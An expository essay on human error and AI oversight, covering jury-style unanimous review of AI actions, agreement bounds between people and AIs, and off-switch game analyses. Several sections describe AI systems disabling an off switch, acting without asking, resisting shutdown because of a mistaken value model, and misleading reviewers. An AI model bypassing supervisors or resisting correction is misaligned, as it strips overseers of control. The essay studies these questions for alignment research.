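Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror privately sees a clue that is right 70% of the time. The jurors think convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A naive juror votes as her own clue suggests. A strategic juror notices that her vote changes the verdict only if everybody else votes to convict. On a jury of six where the others vote naively, those five votes to convict would mean that five clues point to guilt. Even if her own clue points to innocence, the defendant is then about 97% likely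 to be guilty, so she should vote to convict.

If all the jurors reasoned like this and ignored their clues, though, their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, a juror whose clue points to innocence therefore votes to convict only some of the time. Call that chance σ. It must leave her indifferent between her two votes, which on a jury of n people requires:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3σ)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7σ)ⁿ⁻¹

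The left side is proportional to the chance that the defendant is guilty, the juror's clue is wrong and all the others vote to convict. The right side is the matching quantity when the defendant is innocent and the clue is correct. Solving for σ gives 0.31 with three jurors and 0.65 with six.

| Jury that must be unanimous | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted | Wrong verdicts overall |
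|---|---|---|---|
| 3 naive jurors | 2.7% | 34.3% | 34.2% |
| 3 strategic jurors | 14.1% | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| 6 naive jurors | 0.07% | 11.8% | 44.2% |
| 6 strategic jurors | 18.6% | 51.5% | 33.6% |

A jury of six strategic jurors convicts far more innocent people than a jury of six naive ones, and also more than a jury of three strategic ones. But it reaches fewer wrong verdicts overall, which is the jurors' goal. Because they share that goal, their best joint plan is still the best case by their own standard. A society would do better with the naive jury of six if it considers convicting an innocent person more than about 2.1 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

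The voting rule matters more here than the jurors' sophistication. If four of six votes are enough to convict, and the jurors vote according to their clues, the jury convicts 7.0% of innocent defendants and 74.4% of guilty ones. A strategic juror has no reason to vote differently. Her vote changes the verdict only when the others are split three to two for conviction, and in that case a clue pointing to innocence makes the odds of guilt even.

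In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put groups of three or six people in an equivalent situation, with either majority or unanimity rule and with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But according to the working-paper version, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (2000), the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

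The working paper explains both findings with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which everyone is noisily rational and allows for the errors of others. Under unanimity, one accidental vote to acquit blocks a conviction, while one accidental vote to convict usually changes nothing, so errors that are equally likely in either direction make acquittal more likely. If six strategic jurors each reversed 10% of their votes by accident and nobody adjusted for this, they would convict 12.2% of the innocent instead of 18.6%, and 29.6% of the guilty instead of 51.5%.

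Real jurors also talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model and identifies conditions under which rational jurors vote according to their own information. Unanimity then avoids wrong verdicts better than any other rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result therefore depends as much on the assumption that jurors can't communicate as on the assumption that they are rational.

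### What carries over to supervising an AI

The jury calculation applies directly to a company that lets an AI take a risky action only if every human reviewer approves. Approving an action corresponds to convicting, and an unsafe action corresponds to an innocent defendant. A reviewer who reasons that her approval matters only if all her colleagues have approved will discount her own doubts. If reviewers reason this way, the table gives the rate at which unsafe actions get through, assuming that half of all proposed actions are unsafe and each reviewer is right 70% of the time. The company could avoid the problem by asking reviewers to compare notes before they vote, or by requiring fewer approvals. An analysis that assumes reviewers simply report what they see would be too optimistic about safety, because real reviewers may be more strategic.

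The distinction between complements and substitutes also applies to how companies pay annotators. If pay depends on agreeing with colleagues, a careful annotator who knows that some of them favour long answers has a reason to favour long answers herself. A small group's habit can then spread through the whole data set, as in the calculation with s = 0.8. Paying annotators to find faults that others missed would have the opposite effect. Both effects disappear if each annotator works alone and her pay doesn't depend on anybody else's answers, which leaves the ordinary problem of averaging their errors.

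An alignment analysis that replaces error-prone people with better ones but holds the AI's behaviour fixed is like Handel's calculation that reduced inertia with premiums fixed, and it can get the sign of the effect wrong. If the short-sighted driver stopped overtaking, for example, her trip would improve, but the AI would have to guess what she wants.

The economic results apply less well to AI alignment when they depend on knowing what people want. Experimenters can tell their subjects what each item is worth, and Handel could compare plans in dollars. Gode and Sunder's restriction blocked every losing trade because the program already had each trader's values. An AI developer can forbid some actions that are bad for nearly everyone, but can't block every choice that conflicts with a particular person's goals without first learning those goals.

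Markets and AI training can also respond differently to people's mistakes. The firm's premiums followed its employees' medical costs and weren't aimed at anyone's weaknesses. An AI trained to win people's approval may come to favour whatever misleads them, so errors that were harmless, or even useful, in a market could do much more damage. The jury calculation also requires the reviewers' clues to be independent, and they won't be if the AI misleads all the reviewers in the same way. If all six see the same misleading report and follow it, they will approve an unsafe action about as often as one reviewer would.

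## How long a person and an AI take to agree

The most explicit best-case claim in alignment theory, Nayebi's, is about how much people and AIs must tell each other before they agree. It builds on an older theorem about people who have less to disagree about. But people can agree immediately and still be wrong, as six reviewers would if they all believed the same misleading report.

### Reasoners who start from the same beliefs

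In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior (the probabilities they start with, before learning anything privately) can't "agree to disagree". If both update by Bayes' rule, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

Suppose a person and an AI both start out believing that a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time. Her test comes out safe, so her estimate that the program is safe is 80%. The AI's test comes out unsafe, so its estimate is 20%. When she announces 80%, the AI infers that her test came out safe, combines that with its own result and moves to 50%. When it announces 50%, she can infer its result and also moves to 50%. This only works because each knows how the other turns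 evidence into an estimate. If the AI thought she would announce 80% whatever her test showed, it would learn nothing from her announcement.

A person and an AI could reach agreement by telling each other everything they know, but that might take a prohibitive amount of communication, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that they need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits to come within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives a bound on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, where δ is the chance of failure they will accept.

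The reason is that two such people can't keep surprising each other. Say they are estimating a number between 0 and 1 and take turns announcing their estimates. Each new estimate takes account of the one just announced, so its variance over the possible evidence is higher, by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds at least ε²δ to the variance. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so this can last for at most 1/(4ε²δ) messages, which is 250 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

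### Many tasks and no shared starting point

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for the fact that a person and an AI may start from different beliefs and have many things to agree on. It is the latest version of the paper first called *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of tasks, each with its own score | Honesty, privacy and helpfulness make 3 |
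| N | Number of people and AIs who must agree | One person and one AI make 2 |
| D | Number of possible states in a task | Every prompt, with every result the AI's tools might return |
| ε | Largest gap allowed between any two estimates | 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| δ | Allowed chance of failure | 10% |
| ν | Distance between two priors | 0 if they are the same |

Each state has a score between 0 and 1. Nobody knows for certain which state is the true one, but everybody knows which states each of the others can tell apart. For each task, the parties announce the scores they expect until their beliefs are compatible with some shared prior. They then adopt that prior and carry on as in Aaronson's setting. Ideal reasoners, who have unlimited computing power, finish within

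constant × (MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

For one person, one AI and one task, with ε and δ both 0.1 and the constant left out, the first term is 4D and the second is 1.28 million. If 20 yes-or-no features describe the state, D is about a million and the first term is about 4 million. With 50 features, the first term is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so the size of the task soon determines almost all of the total.

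Nayebi proved that this bound stays the same if the parties announce only whether their estimates are high, medium or low, so the guarantee is no worse for a person who can't put an exact number on her opinion.

The formula is an upper bound, meaning that some method never takes longer. To show that agreement must be slow, Nayebi needs a lower bound, which applies to every method. Nayebi's most general lower bound is on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits for some choice of scores and priors, and it doesn't depend on D. For one person, one AI, one task and an ε of 0.01, it is about 27 bits before multiplying by an unknown constant. That is less than it takes to store a four-letter word. The bound becomes very large only when there are a great many tasks or parties, as in Nayebi's extreme case of a separate objective for every possible state.

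A second lower bound, on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, does grow with D. It applies to a narrower class of methods, in which the parties first settle on a shared prior in a particular way and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor. If they already share a prior, ν is 0 and the bound doesn't depend on D.

### From ideal reasoners to real ones

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi presented an "operating principle" that we should avoid in practice anything that is already inefficient for rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi had given the reason in a May 2025 talk, saying that in practice some agents will malfunction, fail to cooperate or be irrational.

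The principle also depends on the claim that such agents do no better than ideal ones. In the latest version of the paper, Nayebi makes this claim outright when setting up the framework, writing that settings with bounded rationality, noisy channels or dishonest messages "can only be harder". The closing discussion is more cautious. There, Nayebi writes that relaxing the ideal assumptions "can exacerbate" the difficulty, whereas an earlier version had "can only exacerbate".

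Nayebi defends the approach in a blog post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, arguing that convenient assumptions weaken a proof that something is feasible but not a proof that it is hard. This argument is sound for a method that has to work for everybody, including ideal reasoners. Whether it also applies to a particular person who isn't an ideal reasoner depends on how her errors affect the conversation.

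### Must limited reasoners be slow?

Nayebi's main evidence that real reasoners do worse is a bound for parties with limited computing power. These parties can look up the score of any state and draw random samples from anyone's prior. To work out what an ideal reasoner would announce, they simulate what the others would have said in many sampled states, which depends on what everyone said before that, and so on back to the start. If each step back requires B samples, a conversation of T messages requires roughly B^T samples. For an ε of 0.1, B must be at least 400, so ten messages would take about 10²⁶ samples. The number of messages grows with D, so the total time is exponential in D.

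This too is an upper bound, and only for one method. Limited reasoners are guaranteed to finish eventually, but another method might be much faster. According to Nayebi's own comparison of frameworks, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* provides a method that works for parties with limited computing power and no shared prior. That paper also proves bounds in Aaronson's setting that depend only on how close the agreement has to be, not on how complicated the problem is.

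Nayebi proves a lower bound for limited reasoners, but it covers only methods that sample in this way. In the proof, two parties have priors that differ by ν because of a rare state. They must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before sending the first message. If ν is one in a million, that means about a million samples, and if ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially.

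A person who already knows what she is afraid of can avoid this search by naming it, which takes 20 bits for one state in a million. The two parties in this example may also disagree very little. Priors that differ by ν can't change the expected score by more than ν/2, so if neither party has private information, they start out within any practical tolerance of each other. They need the samples to discover the rare state, which is a different problem from bringing their expected scores together. Discovering it matters a great deal if the state is a catastrophe, which is the case Nayebi has in mind.

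The paper's most striking number has a similar weakness. It applies to two parties with a shared prior and one task, who count as agreeing even if they differ by as much as half the scale up to half the time. They must also imitate ideal reasoners well enough that an observer of the conversation would have trouble telling the difference. Nayebi calculates that they would perform around 10^(10^13.28) basic operations. That number has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 81.

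In an earlier version of the paper, this example had a single possible state, so the parties had nothing to disagree about. Each could look up its score once, and they would agree exactly without exchanging any messages. An ideal pair would do the same, so imitating one wouldn't be difficult either. The latest version no longer mentions the single state, but the number doesn't depend on D, because the only term that contains D disappears when the parties share a prior. The formula therefore gives the same astronomical figure for a problem that takes two operations, which shows how loose the bound is here. For ideal reasoners with the same tolerances, Aaronson's bound is on the order of eight messages.

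### Agreeing quickly on something false

People can fall short of ideal rationality by believing whatever they hear, as well as by having limited computing power. A person who adopts the AI's estimate agrees with it after one message, regardless of the number of states or how different the two priors were.

Suppose a plan's score is the average of two numbers: how well it fits the person's wishes, which only she knows, and how well it would work, which only the AI knows. Both consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each number. (Nayebi proves the general lower bound with a similar construction, a sum of privately known numbers.) Her number is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.1, so the true score is 0.5. Each first assumes that the other's number is 0.5, so she estimates the score at 0.7 and the AI estimates it at 0.3.

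| Person | Who speaks first | Messages until they agree | Her final estimate | The AI's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | AI | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adopts what she hears | AI | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adopts what she hears | Person | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores what she hears | Person | They never agree | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the AI speaks first, the credulous person agrees with it faster than an ideal reasoner would, but they agree on the wrong score. Over all possible pairs of numbers, their answer would be off by 0.125 on average. The result is worse if the AI assumes she is an ideal reasoner. When she repeats the AI's answer of 0.3, it concludes that her own number must be 0.5, since only then would an ideal reasoner have arrived at 0.3. It treats her repetition as independent confirmation and becomes certain of something false about what she wants. Someone who over-trusts an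 AI's answers is a milder case of the same problem.

Her credulity does no harm if she speaks first, because the AI then has her information before it gives her a number to copy. The stubborn person in the last row shows the opposite problem. She never agrees with the AI, so the two fail by Nayebi's criterion even though the AI has learned exactly what she wanted it to know.

The credulous person is therefore a counterexample to the claim that real people can only take longer to agree than ideal reasoners. With one person and one AI, her credulity can bring the number of bits below the general lower bound by at most a constant factor, because even a single estimate accurate to within ε takes about log(1/ε) bits to send. An AI that sends its estimates to N − 1 credulous people needs about 1/N of the bits that the bound requires for ideal reasoners. Relative to the bound that includes D, the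 reduction can be as large as the task.

Even perfectly rational people can agree without being right. Suppose an action is safe if two switches are in the same position and unsafe otherwise. The person can see one switch and the AI can see the other. Both think the action is 50% likely to be safe, so they agree before either has spoken, even though together they have enough information to know the answer. A person who happened to mention the position of her switch would do better than an ideal reasoner who stopped talking once the two agreed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* therefore treats the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct as separate and open.

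The best-case claim is much stronger if both parties must instead end up within ε of the correct score. In the example of the plan, the AI can't always get the score right to within 0.01 unless it learns the person's number to within 0.02. The person must therefore be able to send at least 25 different messages, which takes nearly 5 bits whether or not either party is rational. Nayebi's larger bounds would need a separate argument, because much of the communication in them is for reconciling different priors, and people with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

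When the disagreement is about what the person values, it also matters who changes their estimate. If the score is how much she would mind an outcome, the AI should adopt her estimate. But Nayebi's criterion doesn't depend on who changes, so an AI that talked her out of her objection would satisfy it equally well.

### When agreement is cheap

Nayebi uses the upper bounds to show that agreement is possible, and doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. Nayebi expects agreement to take exponential time when a method can't exploit any structure in the task. In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi names two kinds of helpful structure: priors with a simple form, and updated beliefs that are easy to sample from.

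The most direct way to reach agreement faster is to agree on fewer things. For example, a coding agent has to write complete, working, well-documented code, but its developers don't have to settle moral philosophy first. For more general use, Nayebi proposes corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and doesn't resist shutdown. The blog post describes a version with five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing the task. With five objectives and an ε of 0.01, the general lower bound for one person and one AI is only about 130 bits before multiplying by the constant factor. The number of parties matters less than it does in the formula, because AIs often have to agree only with people, not with each other.

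The parties may not need to agree on exact scores either. If they only have to choose an action, they can try to agree on which one is best. Even if one scores a plan at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, both may prefer it to every alternative.

Large state spaces are harder to deal with. Nayebi recommends concentrating on situations where a failure would be dangerous, using tests with several rounds of interaction, instead of trying to cover all situations uniformly. If 20 of the 50 features in the earlier example were enough to describe the dangerous situations, the first term of the upper bound would fall from about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ messages to about 4 million. But somebody has to choose the right features, and a person who leaves out an important one will reach agreement sooner without noticing the omission.

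## Whether an AI should defer to a person who makes mistakes

Corrigibility, which Nayebi proposes for general use, requires an AI to accept correction from people who may be wrong. If the AI's only aim is to benefit a person, her mistakes give it a reason to ignore her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when that reason is strong enough for the AI to ignore her.

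### The off-switch game

An AI has a plan worth U to a person. She knows U, but the AI can only guess it. The AI moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. Both players get U if the plan goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

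Let π(U) be the chance that she lets a plan worth U proceed, and let E stand for the average over the AI's guesses. Waiting earns E[π(U)U]. An AI that doesn't wait will act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, so it earns max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A rational person lets the plan proceed only if it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.8. The gain from deferring, Δ, is therefore 0.4, the average loss she prevents.

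Nobody can make Δ larger than a rational person does. Only the first term depends on the person, and because π(U) lies between 0 and 1, π(U)U can't exceed U for a good plan or 0 for a bad one. A rational person reaches both limits. With her, Δ also can't be negative, because she does at least as well as always approving, which earns E[U], and always stopping, which earns 0. Her Δ is positive if the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

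The best-case claim therefore holds in this game. The short-sighted driver did better than the rational one because the AI learned something from her mistake that it could use later. But this game ends with the person's choice, so the AI can't use what it learns from a mistake.

### The direction of the mistakes

A person can stop a good plan or let a bad one through. The table gives the value of deferring to someone who makes one or both of these mistakes with probability e. Acting alone is still worth 0.4.

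| The person's mistakes | e = 20% | e = 40% | When deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.56 | 0.32 | e below 1/3 |
| Only stops good plans | 0.64 | 0.48 | e below 1/2 |
| Only lets bad plans through | 0.72 | 0.64 | e below 1 |

If a supervisor's only mistake is approving bad plans, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone, because an AI acting alone would have carried out those plans anyway. If she approves everything, the two options have the same result, so the AI has no reason to evade her, although she provides no protection. The AI has a strong incentive to evade her when she is too cautious and blocks good plans.

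This reverses if the AI's default is to do nothing. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2. Acting without asking loses 0.5 on average, so an AI that doesn't ask will switch itself off and earn 0. Deferring to a person whose only mistake is stopping good plans can't do worse than 0 on average, but deferring to one whose only mistake is allowing bad plans does worse if she allows more than half of them.

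Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any pattern of error. They showed that the AI's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case. The formula printed in the paper contains errors, but its definitions lead to a simple test. Acting alone is better than deferring if

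chance of a good plan × chance she stops it × average gain > chance of a bad plan × chance she stops it × average loss

The AI weighs the good the person would prevent against the harm she would prevent. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a related result for a broader class of situations. It lists four conditions that together ensure such an AI shuts down when it should, and one of them is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

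A noisily rational person sometimes stops good plans and lets bad ones through, but she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1 in the first example, she stops 27% of the good plans and lets through only 12% of the bad ones, where the stakes are twice as high. Deferring to her is worth about 0.54. It remains better than acting alone as long as β is above about 0.53, and at that value she stops 37% of the good plans. The error rate of 1/3, which assumes both mistakes are equally likely, is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes an AI should tolerate from someone who is more attentive when the stakes are higher.

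### An AI that is sure what she wants

The AI's uncertainty matters as much as the person's reliability. If the AI knows that the plan is worth exactly 0.4, a rational person will approve it, so deferring to her and acting without her are equally good. If she has even a 1% chance of stopping the plan by mistake, the AI does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI certain of a person's preferences is willing to defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

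They also derived a formula for an AI whose guesses about U follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × chance that she overrules the AI's best guess

Here π′(U) measures how steeply her chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. The first term is what the AI gains because her choices track the plan's value. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Only the loss remains if the AI is certain of the plan's value, because σ is then 0, or if she decides by flipping a coin, because π′(U) is then 0.

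An AI is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an AI that is wrongly certain would refuse to defer by the same reasoning, and it can't tell that it is wrong. Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because an AI that unsure of what people want wouldn't be much use.

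The result also assumes that asking has no drawback. In the first example, an AI would stop consulting even a rational person if each question lowered the value of the outcome by more than 0.4. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to any of three assumptions can produce an AI that resists correction: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that her feedback has no drawback. It suggests that behaviour close to corrigibility may still protect people against the worst outcomes. That is plausible if the AI recognizes those outcomes as possible, because asking is worth more when there is more harm to prevent. An AI may also lose by waiting for an answer if it expects a competitor to act first. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether AIs that would each defer on their own still do so together.

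### When the AI misjudges the person

If an AI wrongly thinks that a person is irrational, she ends up worse off. Suppose she never makes mistakes, but the AI believes that she would block 40% of good plans and allow 40% of bad ones. It therefore acts without consulting her and achieves a value of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The whole difference comes from bad plans that she would have stopped. The AI may not discover its error, because it never sees what she would have chosen.

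The AI also earns less if it trusts her too much. If it believes that she is rational but she chooses at random, it defers and earns 0.2 instead of 0.4. In this example, the AI loses more by trusting her too much than by wrongly ignoring a perfect supervisor only if she is wrong more than two thirds of the time.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue for some disobedience. They studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of her orders. The best possible robot with a correct model of her follows every order only if she is rational. If she isn't, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage becomes, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants.

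In their simulations, this advantage could disappear when the robot's model left out something the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, someone who takes a longer route for the view looks irrational to a robot that considers only time and fuel. Including irrelevant features in the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period, check whether its model can explain the person's orders, and keep obeying if the model can't.

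*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more damaging case. An AI has a 10% chance of containing a sign error in its account of what a person values, and it doesn't know this. The error is harmless half the time, but in the other 5% of all cases it makes the AI pursue an outcome worth −50 to her. She orders it to shut down. According to its faulty account, continuing is good for her whatever she wants, so it can only interpret the order as a mistake, and it carries on. She loses 2.5 on average from these cases and can never gain more than 2 in the others, so she would be better off without the AI.

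*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences, or might doubt that deferring would teach it their actual preferences. In either case, it could refuse to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

### When the person knows less than the AI

The person in the original game knows exactly what the plan is worth to her. Real supervisors often don't, but ignorance alone doesn't give an AI reason to bypass a rational person. Suppose she knows the odds in the first example and sees a clue that is right only 60% of the time. When the clue suggests that the plan is bad, there is still a 73% chance that it is good, so she approves it anyway. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.4, the same as acting alone. Deferring to someone who always follows the clue is worth only 0.32, because that person is wrong 40% of the time.

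She can make this correction only because she knows everything that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where both sides have private information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files by running code that an AI has obtained. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the AI knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

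| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best response is to approve only if she has the new system, which earns 1 on average. She and the AI do better if it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, which earns 1.75. So she benefits when the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and earn 2.

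Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. So how often an AI defers is an unreliable measure of how well informed the person is.

### Rational people who look irrational

Some people may appear to make mistakes only because of the questions they face. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe a version of the game in which the AI first learns about a person from her choices between pairs of options, then decides whether to defer to her. As in the original game, the AI has no reason to avoid supervision if the person is fully rational. If she makes random mistakes, the AI defers only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not.

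Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom supplied 30 error-prone comparisons. An AI that kept only its best estimate of their preferences never deferred, while AIs that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on models that give only point predictions. However, the simulated AIs calculated the expected value of each option, and a chatbot trained to follow instructions may use some other method to decide whether to ask.

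The same paper considers a person with two goals that she can't reduce to one. A customer service manager, for instance, may want to save money and to treat customers generously. She may weigh these goals differently from day to day, and so choose the cheap option one day and the generous one the next. An AI that assumes she has a single goal will treat this inconsistency as error, and if it is also certain of what she wants, it will avoid her supervision.

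Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options. They prove that, with this change, neither acting nor doing nothing is ever clearly better than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than the result for a person with one goal, where deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. With two goals, acting without deferring may be better for one goal and worse for the other, and the AI still needs a rule for deciding what to do in that case.

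### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the problem to a series of decisions. At each step the AI either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can change what happens only if the AI asks and she oversees.

One theorem gives two conditions under which the person never loses when the AI gains by acting instead of asking. First, whenever the person or the AI gains by changing their own behaviour, a common score must rise by the same amount. Second, apart from that score, the person must not benefit from being asked. The theorem doesn't assume that the person is rational, because it compares the AI acting alone with the AI asking that same imperfect person. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward, which makes the result true almost by definition. It is still difficult to find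 a reward that reflects what the person cares about.

In one experiment, a simulated AI had learned an efficient route across a grid before the experimenters put lava in its way. The simulated person didn't know where the AI was going and could only replace its move with a random one that avoided the lava. After training, the AI asked for help near danger, reached its goal and never entered the lava. In a second experiment, two language models played the AI and the person in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask for help at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

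Both experiments show that a person can oversee an AI usefully without knowing the best action. But the simulated overseer always recognized lava, and in the second experiment a risky step was always safe if the AI asked and the overseer responded. Overman and Bayati therefore tested whether the AI and the overseer could learn to coordinate, but not what happens if the overseer approves a dangerous action or blocks a safe one.

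### Obeying an order to stop

A developer can also make an AI obey an order to stop without first judging whether the person giving it is rational. When Carey added such a rule to the faulty AI, the person could earn 0.9 on average instead of losing. The rule failed if the AI could bypass the shutdown button. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown orders absolute priority over every other goal, and assume that people make no errors with such a simple instruction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference a stable trait.

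An AI with a fixed rule to defer will follow some mistaken orders. In the first example, an AI that always defers to someone who is wrong 40% of the time earns 0.32 on average, less than the 0.4 it would earn by acting alone. But both figures assume the AI is right that the plan has a 20% chance of being bad. If the chance is really 40%, acting alone loses 0.2 on average, while deferring to the same person still gains 0.04.

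## What random mistakes reveal about one person's preferences

In the off-switch game, a person's mistakes could only make deferring to her less worthwhile, because the game ended before the AI could learn from them. An AI that watches many of her choices can learn from her mistakes how much she prefers one option to another, which it couldn't learn if she always chose perfectly.

Suppose an AI books travel for someone who prefers flying to taking the train. Today's flight has a 20% chance of being cancelled, which would make her miss her meeting. Missing the meeting would be 1 unit worse for her than taking the train. If flying is 1 unit better than the train, the AI should book the flight, which is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 more than the train. If flying is only 0.1 better, it should book the train, because the flight is worth 0.12 less. The AI has seen her choose between flying and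 the train 100 times when there was no risk of cancellation.

| Times she picks the flight, out of 100 | Flight better by 0.1 | Flight better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | 100 | 100 |
| Noisily rational, β = 10 | 73 | 100 |
| Noisily rational, β = 2 | 55 | 88 |
| Noisily rational, β = 0.1 | 50 | 52 |
| Lapses 20% of the time, otherwise perfect | 90 | 90 |

A perfect chooser always picks the flight, so her choices don't tell the AI whether flying is worth the risk. With β = 2, she makes far more mistakes when the gap in value between her options is small, so the AI can work out the gap from how often she makes them. With β = 0.1, she makes so many mistakes that the number is almost the same whether the gap is small or large.

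Some noise is therefore better than none, but the best amount depends on the gap. If the AI knows β, it can measure the gap most precisely when β × gap is about 2.4, where the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. For a gap of 1, 100 choices made with β = 2 are about as useful as 17,000 made with β = 0.1, or 9,000 made with β = 10, where the person makes a mistake only once in 22,000 choices.

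Lapses don't reveal how large the gap is, because they are just as common when it is large as when it is small. They can also hide the size of a gap that other mistakes would reveal. If someone with β = 2 also answers at random 10% of the time, she picks the better flight at most 95% of the time, however much better it is. An AI that ignores her lapses will therefore never estimate the gap at more than about 1.5.

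Whether the noise is useful overall depends on whether the person bears the consequences of each choice. A traveller who picks the train by mistake has to take it, but an annotator who clicks the worse of two answers loses nothing herself, so in her case only the information from the choice matters.

### Which person to ask

If some mistakes are informative, an AI that can choose whom to ask shouldn't always ask the most reliable person. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice for teachers who have the same preferences but different values of β.

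Suppose the AI already knows that A is better than B and thinks the gap in value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. A perfect chooser will pick A either way, so the AI learns nothing about the gap by asking her. If it instead asks someone with β = 2, it becomes 79% confident that the gap is small if she picks B, and 62% confident that the gap is large if she picks A. But if the AI doesn't yet know which option is better, the perfect chooser is the best person to ask.

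Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern numerically when the AI's beliefs followed a bell curve. More rational teachers were better when the AI was very unsure or had no idea which option was better. A teacher with a β of about 1 could be better when the AI was fairly sure which option was better and needed to learn how much better it was.

They also proved that an AI asking endless random questions will eventually learn the true preferences if every teacher's β is above zero and finite. Each answer then provides, on average, some evidence against any false theory of what the teachers want. The proof doesn't cover perfect teachers, who give the same answers under any two theories that rank every pair the same way. The theorem is only about what the AI eventually learns, so it doesn't show that the AI learns faster from less rational teachers.

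To test speed, they simulated 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each question, the AI chose the teacher whose answer it calculated would improve its beliefs most on average. Over 100 questions, it learned more accurately than an AI that always asked the most rational teacher, one that picked teachers at random or one that always asked a teacher with β = 1. It asked more rational teachers first and moved to less rational ones as it became more confident.

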